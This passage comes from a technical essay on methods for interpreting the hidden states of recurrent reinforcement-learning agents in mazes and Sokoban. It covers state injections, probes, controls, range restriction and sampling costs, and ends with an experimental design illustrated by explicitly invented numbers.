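A detour that only the explorer made increases the first average but not the second, so the difference between the two shows how much the recipient cut out detours. This difference was 0.52 metres with the trained memory, 0.21 with an empty one and 0.23 with the untrained one.

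Recipients also crossed areas that the explorer had never entered. In episodes where the explorer had been less efficient than average, the recipient's path averaged 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the explorer's path, and 0.55 metres on the way back from the goal. The explorer's memory therefore supported guesses about open space the explorer hadn't visited, for example that an agent could cut diagonally across a room.

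Wijmans and colleagues then trained decoders to estimate from the explorer's memory where it had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders that received a memory from a different episode. Positions on detours were harder to recover than others, and the researchers concluded that agents forget their detours.

This conclusion is plausible, but the decoding results have another possible explanation. The network always receives its current position relative to the start. A decoder with access to that position can estimate earlier points on a fairly direct path by interpolating between it and the start, even if the network has stored none of them. This doesn't work for detours. So the network may have forgotten the whole path, even though only the detours look forgotten. A useful baseline would be a decoder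 that receives only the current position, the goal and the number of steps taken.

The error measure can exaggerate the difference as well. For detours, the researchers divided the error by the distance between the agent's current and earlier positions. An error of 1 metre counts as 0.25 if the agent is now 4 metres away, but as 1.0 if it is 1 metre away. A detour brings the agent back to roughly where it left its route, so small distances may be more common in detours. Reporting the errors in metres would show whether the measure exaggerated the difference.

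If agents do forget their detours, states recorded at the end of a run may contain the layout of a house but not the dead ends the agent tried. An analyst could then study those dead ends only in states recorded during the search.

The researchers also used an untrained network as a control when they trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory and measured how much it overlapped the real plan. For blind agents, the overlap was 32.5% with the trained memory and 12.5% with the untrained one. For agents with a depth camera, the untrained memory did slightly better, at 42.9% against 40.1%, although the trained memory scored higher on a second measure. Apparently, an untrained network can retain so much information from rich observations that training the network adds little to the decoder's score.

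### Controls for injections

The two partial injections in the maze serve to some extent as controls for each other. Randomising a few high-correlation directions removed the head start, while randomising all the others did not. But this comparison is fair only if the two changes moved the hidden state by similar distances, and neither maze paper reports those distances.

CCA scales its coordinates so that each has a variance of 1 across the sample. Randomising one coordinate therefore looks like the same operation as randomising another, but the two could easily move the hidden state by different distances. Suppose the hidden states have a standard deviation of 2 in one coordinate's direction and 0.1 in another's. Replacing the first coordinate with a random value moves the hidden state about 20 times as far as replacing the second. If the top CCA directions are also those in which the hidden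 states vary most, randomising them may do more damage simply because it changes the hidden state more.

Five controls would cover the main alternatives:

| State to inject | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Settled state, converted to CCA coordinates and back without changes | The conversion itself loses information |
| Settled state, changed by the same distance in random directions | Any change of this size has the same effect |
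| Settled state, changed by the same distance in low-correlation directions | The correlation with routes makes no difference |
| Settled state from another maze | Any settled state speeds up the agent |
| Exploratory state from the same maze | The agent had the information before it settled |

The first control is necessary whenever the analyst reduces the data with PCA before CCA, as Li and colleagues do in their main analysis. Converting the coordinates back into activations does not restore the components that PCA discarded. Both partial injections would lack those components, and an agent might perform badly for that reason alone.

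Random directions partly overlap with the ones under test. In a 128-dimensional space, an average of 10/128, or about 8%, of a random direction's squared length lies within the space spanned by the top 10 CCA directions. A random change of length 1 therefore typically moves the state by about 0.28 within that space. The analyst can remove this part and rescale the rest to the original length.

Random directions can also be too easy to beat, because the hidden states may hardly vary along most of them and the network may not use them. Low-correlation directions with similar variance and the top 10 principal components are harder tests. If keeping only the top 10 principal components works as well as keeping only the top 10 CCA directions, the agent needs most of the variation in its hidden state, and the match with route images adds nothing to the explanation.

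The network also recovers faster from changes in some directions than in others. If it contracts strongly in the low-correlation directions, it will erase random values there within a few steps, and the agent will perform well whether or not those directions normally carry information. To check whether they do, the analyst can track how quickly each type of change fades, or repeat the randomisation at every step.

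If a state comes from a maze with the same start and goal but different obstacles, its advantage over an empty memory can come only from knowing where the goal is, or from being in a settled state at all. If the goal differs too, only being in a settled state can explain an advantage. An agent with the wrong memory may also take longer than 250 steps, because it first tries to follow a route that doesn't exist. That would be strong evidence that it relies on the layout information in the state.

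Exploratory states need a different baseline, which is the time the agent had left before settling in the original run. Suppose an agent settles after 250 steps, and the analyst saves its hidden state at a reset after 200 steps. If the analyst injects this complete state at the start of the same maze, the agent will continue the original run and settle 50 steps later. This equals the typical result for a complete settled state, but the analyst learns nothing new about the exploratory state from it. A partial injection is more informative. For each reset during the search, the analyst can keep only the top CCA directions and compare the settling time with the baseline. If the two match from the second attempt on, the directions found in settled cycles already carry the agent's knowledge while it is still exploring. If they match only at the end, the agent stores that knowledge differently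 during the search.

All conditions should use the same mazes so that the analyst can compare results maze by maze. Otherwise, the analyst could mistake the effect of a few easy mazes in one condition for the effect of an injection.

### States that the network never visits

Changing part of a hidden state can produce a combination that never occurs in a real run. Suppose the settled states form a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. The analyst keeps the horizontal coordinate of one state, which is 1, and takes the vertical coordinate from another, which is also 1. Each value occurs on the circle, but the point (1, 1) is about 0.41 from the nearest state. CCA coordinates have the same problem because they are uncorrelated within the sample, as the circle's two coordinates are, but the value of one can still limit the values of the other.

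The network's response to a state with randomised directions may reveal little about its normal operation. The agent may fail because the state was unfamiliar, even if those directions held nothing important. It may also succeed because the network returned to a familiar state within a few steps.

The memory-length test by Wijmans and colleagues shows how unfamiliar states can affect a result. At every step, they rebuilt the agent's memory from only its last k observations, starting from zero. Performance improved until k reached about 1,000, which suggests that the agent used very old information. But they note that this test takes the agent outside its training conditions, because an agent that really started at that point might not have taken the same actions. New agents trained with a fixed memory length of up to 256 steps performed better than the original agents under the same restriction,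 so some of the original loss came from the intervention itself. Agents with a memory length of 256 still performed worse than an unrestricted agent, so long memories did matter.

Several checks can show whether an injected state is realistic. An activation outside the GRU's range of −1 to 1 rules the state out immediately. Beyond that, the analyst can measure the distance to the nearest recorded state:

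d(h) = min over recorded states r of ‖h − r‖

The baseline for d(h) is the same distance measured for real states from mazes left out of the recordings. The injected state is unusual if d(h) exceeds 99% of these baseline distances. The recordings should include exploration as well as settled laps, because a state that is absent from settled laps can be common during the search.

Distance from the average state is not a good substitute. In the circle example, the average is the centre, so the centre would count as the most typical state, even though the network never reaches it.

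Tracking d(h) after the injection also helps. If it returns to normal within two or three steps, the analyst should check which familiar state the network has reached, because that state determines the later behaviour. If it stays high for a whole lap, the run is weak evidence about ordinary navigation. Ordinary recordings can't show what follows a transition that the system would never make by itself, so when an intervention forces one, Déletang and colleagues run separate simulations from the resulting state.

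A safer approach is to inject only states that the network has produced. From a large set of recordings, the analyst picks one group of states that resemble h* in the top CCA directions but differ from it in the others, and a second group with the reverse pattern. These states may come from another maze or another point on a route. Close matches will be scarce, so the method needs many recordings and works best with few directions.

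### What sufficiency and necessity mean here

Keeping the top CCA directions and randomising the rest tests whether the top directions are sufficient for the head start, while randomising the top directions and keeping the rest tests whether they are necessary. Li and colleagues mistakenly call the first a test of necessity in one place, but their figure caption uses the terms correctly.

Sufficiency in this sense does not make the other directions irrelevant, as Li and colleagues conclude. Suppose a network stores copies of one bit in three units and acts on the majority. Randomising one unit changes nothing as long as the other two agree, so each unit looks unnecessary when tested alone, although the network uses all three. An analyst can find such spare copies only by randomising several parts at once. The agent also still observes the maze, so the kept directions need to supply only what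 it cannot see from its current cell.

The necessity result shows only that the agent needs the top directions for its head start. With these directions randomised, agents still learned the maze, presumably because new observations soon replaced the random values, but they took about 250 steps to settle, just like agents that started with an empty memory. To test whether the agent needs these directions throughout a run, the analyst would have to randomise them repeatedly. Li and Liu mention continuous interventions in their methods, and these might be the source of the longer paths and lower success in their introduction.

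Showing that a direction is necessary also doesn't show what it represents. A direction that scales all of the network's outputs up or down could be essential for navigation without containing anything about the route. Substituting a meaningful value gives stronger evidence of what a direction represents than adding noise does. If the analyst replaces the top coordinates with those from a maze whose route turns left at the first junction, and the agent then turns left where it used to turn right, the directions must contain something specific about the route.

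A map and a stored sequence of moves both produce the same lap from the same start, so repeating the lap doesn't distinguish them. Instead, the analyst can inject the settled state and either place the agent on a cell beside its usual route or block one cell of the route with a new obstacle. An agent with a map should soon find a short way round, while one with a stored sequence will walk into walls or search until it reaches a familiar stretch. A failure would be hard to interpret because the new position creates an unfamiliar combination of memory and place, but quick recovery in many mazes would be difficult to explain without something like a map.

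## What settled states leave out

An agent's settled states, reached once it is repeating a route, can show how it follows that route but not how it found it. Neither maze paper analyses the agent's search in detail. Researchers have looked much more closely at the early steps of recurrent agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### How plans form in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Most of these studies use levels with four boxes and an 8 by 8 playing area. The agent sees the whole board, so its hidden state can carry an unfinished plan from one step to the next instead of a memory of what is out of view.

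The best-studied agents use a design called DRC, a stack of three recurrent layers that runs three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The hidden state is laid out like the board, with a group of activations for each square, so an analyst can probe one square at a time.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions form chains that usually connect boxes to targets. To watch these plans form, the researchers held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over those ticks. The chains grew forwards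 from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar probes on about 3,400 hard levels. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, and the one for the agent's directions 72.3%. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases the probe finds. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. They left the first five steps of each episode out of the probes' data because the plan was still forming. When they applied the box probe during thinking steps at the start of a level, the plans it decoded became longer and more accurate as the network computed.

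A probe can read the agent's plan perfectly at the start of a level and still score badly if the agent later changes that plan, because these tests treat what the agent eventually did as the correct answer. A low score could also mean that the probe misreads early states because its training data contained none. An analyst could check for this by training another probe on early states alone.

In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plan directly from single activations. The network has 96 channels, each with one activation per square of the board. In 59 of them, called path channels, a high value on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. The network's weights extend these paths square by square from the boxes and targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along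 a path and erase it.

When two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. In one level, the agent could push a box down and then right, or right and then down. Both paths had similar strength at the first tick, but one had suppressed the other within about two steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both paths stayed active. In the intact network, a state recorded at step 5 would contain the winning path and no trace of the competition.

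The finished plan also wouldn't show why the network chose that path, because it doesn't record when each path formed. The network tends to choose short paths because paths grow only a few squares per tick, so a short one usually connects a box to a target first.

The 2024 study concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't compare several plans before choosing one. Leaving out the first five steps may have contributed to this conclusion, since the competition between plans in the later example ended within those steps. The probes were also poorly suited to finding rival plans, because they output one answer per square and their training labels contained only the path the agent eventually took.

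AI research agents also have more trouble discovering how plans form than what the plans contain. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and withheld the published findings about it. The teams rediscovered 75.8% of the findings on average. They did best on what the probes could decode, and missed that plans grow from both ends.

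### Extra thinking time and wasted moves

A thinking step shows the agent the same board again without carrying out its move. Six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the success rate by 4.7%, according to Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, and more than 16 made it slightly worse. In levels that the agent solved only with the six extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. The extra time apparently let it finish enough of its plan to avoid a push it couldn't undo.

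Agents sometimes take this time for themselves. They walk in a small circle without touching a box, although every step costs them 0.1 points of reward. The researchers found 13,702 such cycles in medium-difficulty levels, most of which began in the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared steps inside cycles with steps outside them, taken from random episodes at the same time since the start:

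| | In cycles | Outside cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Plan's F1 score at the start | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

Plans improved 60% faster during cycles, but they had more room to improve. In cycles, each step closed 0.96 of the 48.9 points that separated the plan from a perfect score, or 2.0%. Outside cycles, a step closed 0.60 of 31.9 points, or 1.9%. The comparison shows that agents cycle when their plans are poor, but it isn't evidence that cycling speeds up planning.

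Other experiments give better evidence that the circles give the agent time to think. Making the agent think for six steps before it moved removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent made the same moves as it had after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. They also trained new agents with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these agents stood still instead of circling, while the total number of steps they spent on either stayed roughly constant.

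These cycles could mislead an analyst who labels states as settled whenever the agent's position repeats, because the hidden state is changing quickly even as the board and the agent return to where they were. Requiring the hidden state to repeat as well avoids this mistake. But once a Sokoban agent has made a level unsolvable, it walks in cycles until time runs out, so a search with this stricter requirement would probably collect mostly states from lost games.

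### Changing the plan changes the moves

All three DRC studies changed the hidden state to test whether the agent uses its plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' directions to the hidden state to make the agent prefer the long one. Depending on the layer, this worked in 90% to 99% of attempts for the agent's own route, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar size. For the route of a box, it worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

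Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues intervened on ordinary hard levels. For a probe with direction p, they made the smallest change to the hidden state h that raised the probe's output to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

Intervening with the box probe changed the agent's move as intended in 49% of cases. The rate rose to 82.5% when a case counted as a success if any alternative direction worked, excluding pushes that would obviously trap the box. The figures for the agent-direction probe were only 7% and 21%, although its F1 score was 72%. In most cases, the network formed a better plan and followed it once the intervention stopped, so even a successful change to the plan may last only briefly.

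Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues reached 86.3% for boxes and 53.2% for the agent by changing the path channels directly. The box figure is too close to the probes' 82.5% to be a clear improvement, but the agent figure is far above the probes' 21%. They attribute the probes' weaker effects to weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

They also erased the values that the path channels carried over from the previous step, so the network had to recompute them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the values in the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing those in 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The agent relies on what it computed at earlier steps, even though it can see the whole board.

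### Agents that look alike once they have planned

Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared Sokoban agents of different depths. Agents that carried their hidden state from step to step needed only two to four layers of computation per step, while those that didn't kept benefiting from more depth, in one case up to 16 layers. A shallow agent with carried state began with a less complete plan than a deeper one but caught up over the next few steps. An analyst who recorded only later states would conclude that the two agents plan in the same way.

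In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that carries no state between moves. It repeats the same block of layers on the current board until its choice of move stops changing. A probe for the next box push was correct 50% of the time after one repetition and 75% after 16. For the sixteenth push ahead, accuracy rose only from 27% to 30%. The settled state is best for reading the next push, while the earlier repetitions show how the choice developed. But the agent stopped before 16 repetitions in over 95% of trajectories, so probing the state where it stops would better describe the plan it acts on.

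### The unstudied search in the maze

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the path from the initial hidden state to the stable cycle remains unexplored, and suggest that the agent's learning method could be found there. All of the agent's adaptation to a new maze happens on this path.

They propose studying how the agent uses reward signals to reach the cycle. In the maze, however, the network receives no reward as an input, so it has to detect success from its observations, perhaps from the sudden change of surroundings when the environment returns it to the start. It would therefore be good to start with the first few steps after the first reset. If the agent's hidden state changes distinctively there, and preventing that change makes the next attempt as long as the first, the analyst has probably found part of the learning method.

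Recordings of settled laps can't replace recordings made during the search, because by the time an agent has settled, it may no longer store how it searched. Blind navigation agents forgot their detours, which suggests this can happen.

### The cost of a narrow range

Settled states also have a statistical cost. They vary less than the states of whole runs, and less variation usually means weaker correlations. Suppose that an activation h depends on a variable x according to

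h = bx + noise

and that their correlation in whole runs is ρ. The analyst then keeps only states in which the standard deviation of x is u times its original value. If b and the noise stay the same, the correlation becomes

r = uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

For ρ = 0.80 and u = 0.5, this is 0.40 / √(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.55. The network still responds to x as before, but noise accounts for a larger share of the variation in h. Statisticians call this range restriction.

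| Remaining spread of x | Correlation | Samples needed to estimate b equally well |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 1× |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.8× |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4× |
| 25% | 0.32 | 16× |
| 10% | 0.13 | 100× |

The last column assumes independent samples, but repeated laps are not independent. An analyst who compares exploratory and settled states should report b and the spread of x as well as the correlation, because a narrower range of x can lower the correlation and be mistaken for a weaker code.

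The noise may shrink too, which is the main argument for settled states. If its standard deviation falls to v times its original value, the formula becomes

r = uρ / √(v²(1 − ρ²) + u²ρ²)

When the spread of x and the noise both fall by half, the correlation stays at 0.80. If the spread halves but the noise falls to a quarter, the correlation rises to 0.94. A settled sample is therefore cleaner only if the noise shrinks by a larger factor than the spread, which may be true for some variables and not others.

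Some variables are constant across settled states. On every settled lap, the agent has already found the goal, and its distance from its usual route is zero. Nothing in a settled sample can correlate with these variables, so a probe can't learn to read them from it.

### Variables that a fixed route ties together

Other variables vary on settled laps, but only together. If a route passes through each cell once, the agent's position and the number of steps it has taken determine each other, and either one determines its next move. Unlike the visitation problem, this one isn't solved by visiting every cell equally often.

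Take an agent that walks along a straight corridor, and an activation with the value

h = w₁ × position + w₂ × steps

As long as the agent moves one cell per step, its position equals the number of steps it has taken. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) on position and step count then give the same activation at every step, so no probe can tell a code for position from a step counter, however many error-free laps are recorded. If the agent bumps into a wall once, it might be at position 3 after 4 steps. The three sets of weights now give activations of 3, 4 and 3.5, so recording this one state can distinguish them.

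Recording more routes helps less than it might seem. A route of 18 moves from the top left corner of the maze to the bottom right contains only moves right and down. If rows and columns count from zero, then at every cell of every such route

row + column = steps taken

and the distance left to the goal, in moves, is 18 minus that number. Different routes separate position from the next move, because the agent may turn right in one maze and go down from the same cell in another. But even a thousand of these routes can't show whether an activation tracks time, distance from the start or distance to the goal. Longer routes that go back up or left around an obstacle can separate them. So can the detours and collisions of an ordinary search.

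Recording more laps doesn't solve the problem either, and the resulting errors can be systematic. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examined models that explain a neuron's activity by both outside stimuli and the activity of other neurons. When several sets of weights could explain the data equally well, common fitting methods produced weights that were biased as well as more scattered. Choosing which terms to include before estimating their weights reduced the bias. In the corridor, though, that choice would only determine whether the analyst calls the code "position" or "time".

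### Estimating the network's dynamics

The same problem affects anyone who fits a simple model to recorded states. Consider a linear model of the maze agent,

h(t+1) = A h(t) + B o(t)

where the observation o(t) has one number for each of the nine cells. To predict one activation, the model needs 128 weights for the previous hidden state and 9 for the observation, 137 in total. An 18-step lap supplies 18 equations for these 137 unknowns. Once the agent has fully settled, another lap supplies the same 18 equations again, so at least 119 combinations of weights remain undetermined.

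In system identification, engineers estimate a system's equations from its inputs and outputs. They need inputs that vary enough to affect every part of the system, which they call persistently exciting inputs. For an artificial network, the analyst already has the true weights and can compute the response to any input. Too little variation in the inputs becomes a problem when the analyst replaces the network with a simpler fitted model, or studies a brain, whose connections are mostly unknown.

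*A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) simulated a network with weak connections, where neurons fired independently enough for its method to estimate which ones were connected. Adding a few neurons with strong connections that drove the rest made many neurons fire together. The recording then contained too few distinct patterns of activity, and the estimated connections no longer matched the true ones, even for the original weak connections.

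Stable activity isn't always a poor sample, however. Take a single unit with the rule

h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + noise

Suppose a unit's value at each step is 0.5 times its previous value. Without noise, the unit settles at zero, and a recording of it there fits any coefficient, because any coefficient times zero is zero. With independent noise added at each step, successive values have a correlation of 0.5, so the coefficient can be estimated from the recording. The noise doesn't change how stable the unit is, but only the noisy recording shows how the unit responds to disturbances.

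In *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) extend this idea to large networks. They show that direct connections between neurons produce fast peaks in the correlations between their activity, while indirect paths produce slower ones. An analyst can therefore estimate the direct connections from high-frequency correlations without recording the whole network. They tested the method on a simulated network of 1,000 neurons by recording 200 of them for 5.6 hours.

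The method requires activity that is steady overall but irregular from neuron to neuron. It doesn't apply to recordings in which large groups of neurons follow strong shared patterns. A maze agent on its usual lap is probably closer to the second case, because its whole hidden state follows one loop and a greedy agent in an unchanging maze adds no noise.

### What perturbations can restore

A defender of settled states can reply that analysts don't have to rely on natural variation, because they can disturb a settled agent in many directions and record how it responds. This would supply the missing equations in the linear model. It would also separate position from time, since a step counter advances when the analyst holds the agent in place for one step, while a code for position doesn't change.

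This reply answers much of the statistical objection, but small disturbances only explore states near the cycle. In the one-unit memory from the fixed-point search, for example, small pushes from the positive value always fade, so they reveal nothing about the negative one. The memory flips only if a push takes the unit across the boundary at zero. In a network with 128 activations, pushes large enough to cross such a boundary can also produce states that never occur in a real run.

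A settled agent also keeps what it has learned about the maze after a disturbance. If the analyst moves it to an unfamiliar part, its recovery shows what an agent does when it already knows much of the layout, which an agent on its first attempt does not. To record how an agent learns the layout, the analyst has to start from an empty hidden state, and most of the states that follow will be exploratory.

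### Tasks that settle slowly or never

Some agents provide few settled states to record. When Li and colleagues added noise to the hidden states of trained agents, recovery was slow in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish. In both, enemies, projectiles or fish move independently of the agent, which has to keep reacting to them. The hidden state still partly returned to a stable pattern in some levels of these games.

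The researchers attribute the slow recoveries to this constant movement, which prevents a short sequence of observations and actions from repeating. That explains why the hidden state may not form a closed loop, but it explains less well why a disturbed hidden state stays away from the undisturbed one. Under the contraction argument, two hidden states that receive the same observations move closer together whether or not the observations repeat. The network must therefore contract more weakly in these games, unless the disturbed agent's actions changed what it saw. Feeding the disturbed and undisturbed networks the same recorded observations would distinguish these explanations.

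In tasks without episodes, nothing returns the agent to a starting point. Li and colleagues suggest that agents in such tasks might settle at fixed points or follow chaotic attractors, but they haven't tested whether the match between hidden states and behaviour extends to these agents. An agent that holds a pole upright may come to rest, and its settled states would show little more than a balanced pole. A chaotic attractor never repeats exactly, so a test for closed loops would reject every state on it. A Sokoban level ends as soon as the agent solves it, so there are no later laps to record.

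### Rare errors and new situations

Settled laps are a particularly poor source of mistakes. A greedy agent that has fully settled in an unchanging maze makes an error on every lap or on none, so a thousand laps count as one observation of its error rate. Requiring each lap to reach the goal also excludes whole mazes. Li and Liu's agent failed in about 400 of its test mazes, and a sample of successful laps would contain no states from those mazes.

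Patterns found in an agent's successes may not hold in its failures. In the levels that Rusch and colleagues' agent solved, it used about 6 repetitions per move when one push remained and more than 10 when 19 remained. In the levels it failed to solve, the number of repetitions had no meaningful relationship with the number of pushes left. An analyst who looked only at solved levels would conclude that the agent computes for longer on harder positions, and would miss the exception.

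Responses to new situations need their own recordings for a similar reason. Suppose a new obstacle blocks a cell on the agent's usual route. The first patch that shows the obstacle differs from the one the agent saw at that point on every earlier lap, so the agent's next hidden state will probably be new too. The agent might find a way round, return to an earlier junction or keep walking into the obstacle. Its settled states can suggest which to expect, but to find out, the analyst has to record the steps after the change, starting with the first.

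## Choosing, combining and reporting samples

Every sample leaves something out, so the analyst should write down the question before choosing a sample. The table covers five common questions about a recurrent agent.

| Question | Sample to use | Main blind spot | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the agent do in normal use? | Complete on-policy runs | Rare situations | Plot new transitions against the number of runs |
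| What strategy does it settle on? | Settled laps, plus replayed cycles for extra routes | The search, and mazes the agent never solves | Release a running agent from the sampled states |
| What can it represent? | Random play alongside on-policy runs | Skilled play that random actions never reach | Test each sample's probe on the other sample |
| How does it adapt? | Exploratory states from runs that start with an empty hidden state | Knowledge and elapsed time grow together | Compare mazes at the same step, some solved and some not |
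| What does it do when disturbed? | States recorded after a disturbance in a running agent | Some disturbances create states that no real run contains | Measure the distance to the nearest recorded state |

"What an agent can represent" can mean what the trained network encodes over a wide range of histories, which random play shows, or what a network of the same design could learn to encode, which a supervised capacity test shows. A slow-point search is more useful than either method for finding out how long the network can hold a memory.

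An analyst who can make only one recording should save complete on-policy runs from the first step. These runs contain the exploration and the settled laps, and they provide starting states for a slow-point search and observations for a replay.

Analysing the samples separately and then comparing the results is usually best. Agreement is stronger evidence when the samples miss different states. Settled laps and filtered replay cycles for the same routes are nearly the same data, so their results will almost inevitably agree. Agreement between settled laps and random play is much less likely to arise by chance.

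### What each sample costs

The replay procedure of Li and colleagues runs the network from 100,000 random hidden states for 1,000 steps each, or 10⁸ updates for a single route. The table compares this with other samples for an agent that searches for 250 steps and then walks an 18-step lap.

| Sample | Calculation | Network updates |
|---|---|---|
| One settled lap from each of 4,000 mazes | 4,000 × 268 | 1.1 million |
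| Random play of the same length | 4,000 × 268 | 1.1 million |
| 4,000 recorded states, relaxed for 25 steps | 4,000 × 25 | 0.1 million |
| Slow-point search, 18 observations, 1,000 starts each | 18 × 1,000 × 5,000 × 3 | 270 million |
| Replay of one route, 100,000 starts | 100,000 × 1,000 | 100 million |
| Replay of one route, 3,000 starts, 8 laps | 3,000 × 144 | 0.4 million |

The figure for the slow-point search assumes 5,000 adjustments per start, each taking about as much computation as three updates because it also requires calculating a gradient. Relaxation, slow-point searches and replay all need recorded runs first, so their computation is in addition to that in the first row.

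Replaying one route takes as many updates as running the agent in about 373,000 mazes, but a graphics processor that sustains ten trillion multiplications per second would need only about half a second per route, or three hours for 20,000 routes. Storage is a bigger problem because saving one lap from every start takes about 0.9 gigabytes per route, or 18 terabytes for 20,000 routes. The analyst should therefore merge identical orbits before saving them.

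Counting updates also overstates the compute that replay needs in games with image observations. In an ordinary run, the game has to draw every frame and the network has to encode it. In a replay, the network needs to encode each recorded frame only once, because the encoding doesn't depend on the hidden state.

One start is often enough. The analyst can reproduce the cycle the agent was already on by starting from the hidden state recorded at the beginning of the settled lap. One start is also enough if the analyst has shown that the replayed observations contract the whole range of hidden states, because every start then leads to the same cycle.

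An analyst looking for other orbits has to decide how small a share of the starts an orbit can attract and still matter. As with rare events in ordinary runs, a 95% chance of finding an orbit takes 299 starts if it attracts 1% of them, and 2,995 if it attracts 0.1%. With 100,000 starts, the analyst has the same chance of finding an orbit that attracts only 0.003%. If ten orbits each attract at least 1% of starts, 528 starts are enough for a 95% chance of finding all ten.

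The share of starts that lead to each orbit is unknown in advance, but the analyst can begin with 300 starts and keep doubling. To decide when to stop, the analyst can use the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use for unseen species. It divides the number of orbits found exactly once by the number of starts so far to estimate the share of further starts that would lead to undiscovered orbits. If four orbits have each been found exactly once in 1,000 starts, about 0.4% of further starts would lead to new ones.

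The number of steps matters too. If distances shrink at a rate of 0.1 per step, a typical random start comes within 10⁻⁵ of its cycle after about eight laps. At the slow rate of 0.004, this takes almost 3,500 steps, however many starts the analyst uses.

### A worked design for the maze agent

Suppose an analyst wants to test the claim that, once the agent has reached the goal, a direction in its hidden state shows whether the goal is to its left or right, both during the rest of the search and on settled laps. The analyst also wants to test whether the agent uses this information to choose its moves.

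The main rival explanation is that a probe for the goal's side only decodes the agent's next move. These are hard to tell apart on settled laps, because an agent taking a direct route to a goal on the right mostly moves right. During the search, the agent often moves away from the goal, so the two can be told apart.

The analyst should write down the claim, the rival explanation and a decision rule before running anything. When comparing two training algorithms, Allchin stated in advance which result would support which explanation. Because of the outcome, Allchin had to give up the stronger claim that a network can't learn the hidden state from a reward at the end of an episode.

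The study could then go as follows:

1. Define "settled" by behaviour alone. The agent has settled at the start of the first three consecutive successful attempts that follow the same route.
2. Place the start and goal in random cells of 2,500 mazes. Run the agent greedily from an empty hidden state for up to 1,000 steps in each, and save everything, including the runs in which it never settles.
3. Divide each run into the steps before the first arrival at the goal, the steps between that arrival and settling, and the settled laps.
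4. From each maze, take one settled lap and an equal number of exploratory states from between the first arrival and settling. Leave out cells in the goal's own column.
5. Fit the same linear probe twice on 2,000 of the mazes, once to exploratory states and once to settled states. Test both probes on both kinds of state in the other 500.
6. Compute a floor for each phase with a classifier that receives only the current patch, the last move, the next move and the time since the start.
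7. Change the goal's side in the hidden state of a running agent and record where it goes.

The recording takes at most 2.5 million updates, a fortieth of the cost of replaying one route with 100,000 starts.

Step 4 should control for the agent's position. If the goal is equally likely to be in any other column, the agent's column alone is enough to guess the goal's side correctly 78% of the time, because a goal is usually to the right of an agent near the left edge. The analyst can remove this advantage by weighting the states so that left and right are equally common in every column and phase. The two outermost columns must be excluded, since the goal can lie on only one side of them.

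The first ten steps of each run are a negative control, as long as the agent hasn't reached the goal yet. The agent has no information then about which side the goal is on, so a probe that scores above the floor on those steps indicates a leak in the design. Later steps of the first attempt are less suitable because an unsuccessful search of the left half is evidence that the goal is on the right.

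For the injection, let w be the probe's weights and b its offset, so that the sign of w·h + b gives the goal's side. An edit along w might change the current move directly, because the output layer is linear too. To prevent this, the analyst removes from w the three directions that alter the differences between the four moves' scores and calls the remainder v. The edited state is

h′ = h − 2(w·h + b) × v / ‖v‖²

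This exactly reverses the probe's reading and leaves the current move unchanged, so any effect on behaviour must come from later steps. The analyst records whether the agent heads for the new side at the next junction where both sides are open, and compares the result with that of equally long random edits that also leave the current move unchanged.

Choosing this measure in advance is important. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary audit of a medical model that labels patients as urgent. Several components seemed important because they raised the probability of "urgent", but they had little effect on the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "not urgent", or even reduced it.

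The following invented numbers show three possible outcomes. In all three, the floor is 60% for exploratory states and 80% for settled ones. Under the decision rule, a probe must beat the floor by at least 10 points.

| Invented result | Shared code | Separate codes | Readable only when settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory probe, exploratory states | 88% | 87% | 61% |
| Exploratory probe, settled states | 91% | 56% | 63% |
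| Settled probe, settled states | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Settled probe, exploratory states | 85% | 54% | 59% |
| New side chosen after settled-probe edit, settled lap | 55% | 52% | 11% |
| New side chosen after settled-probe edit, search | 48% | 12% | 10% |
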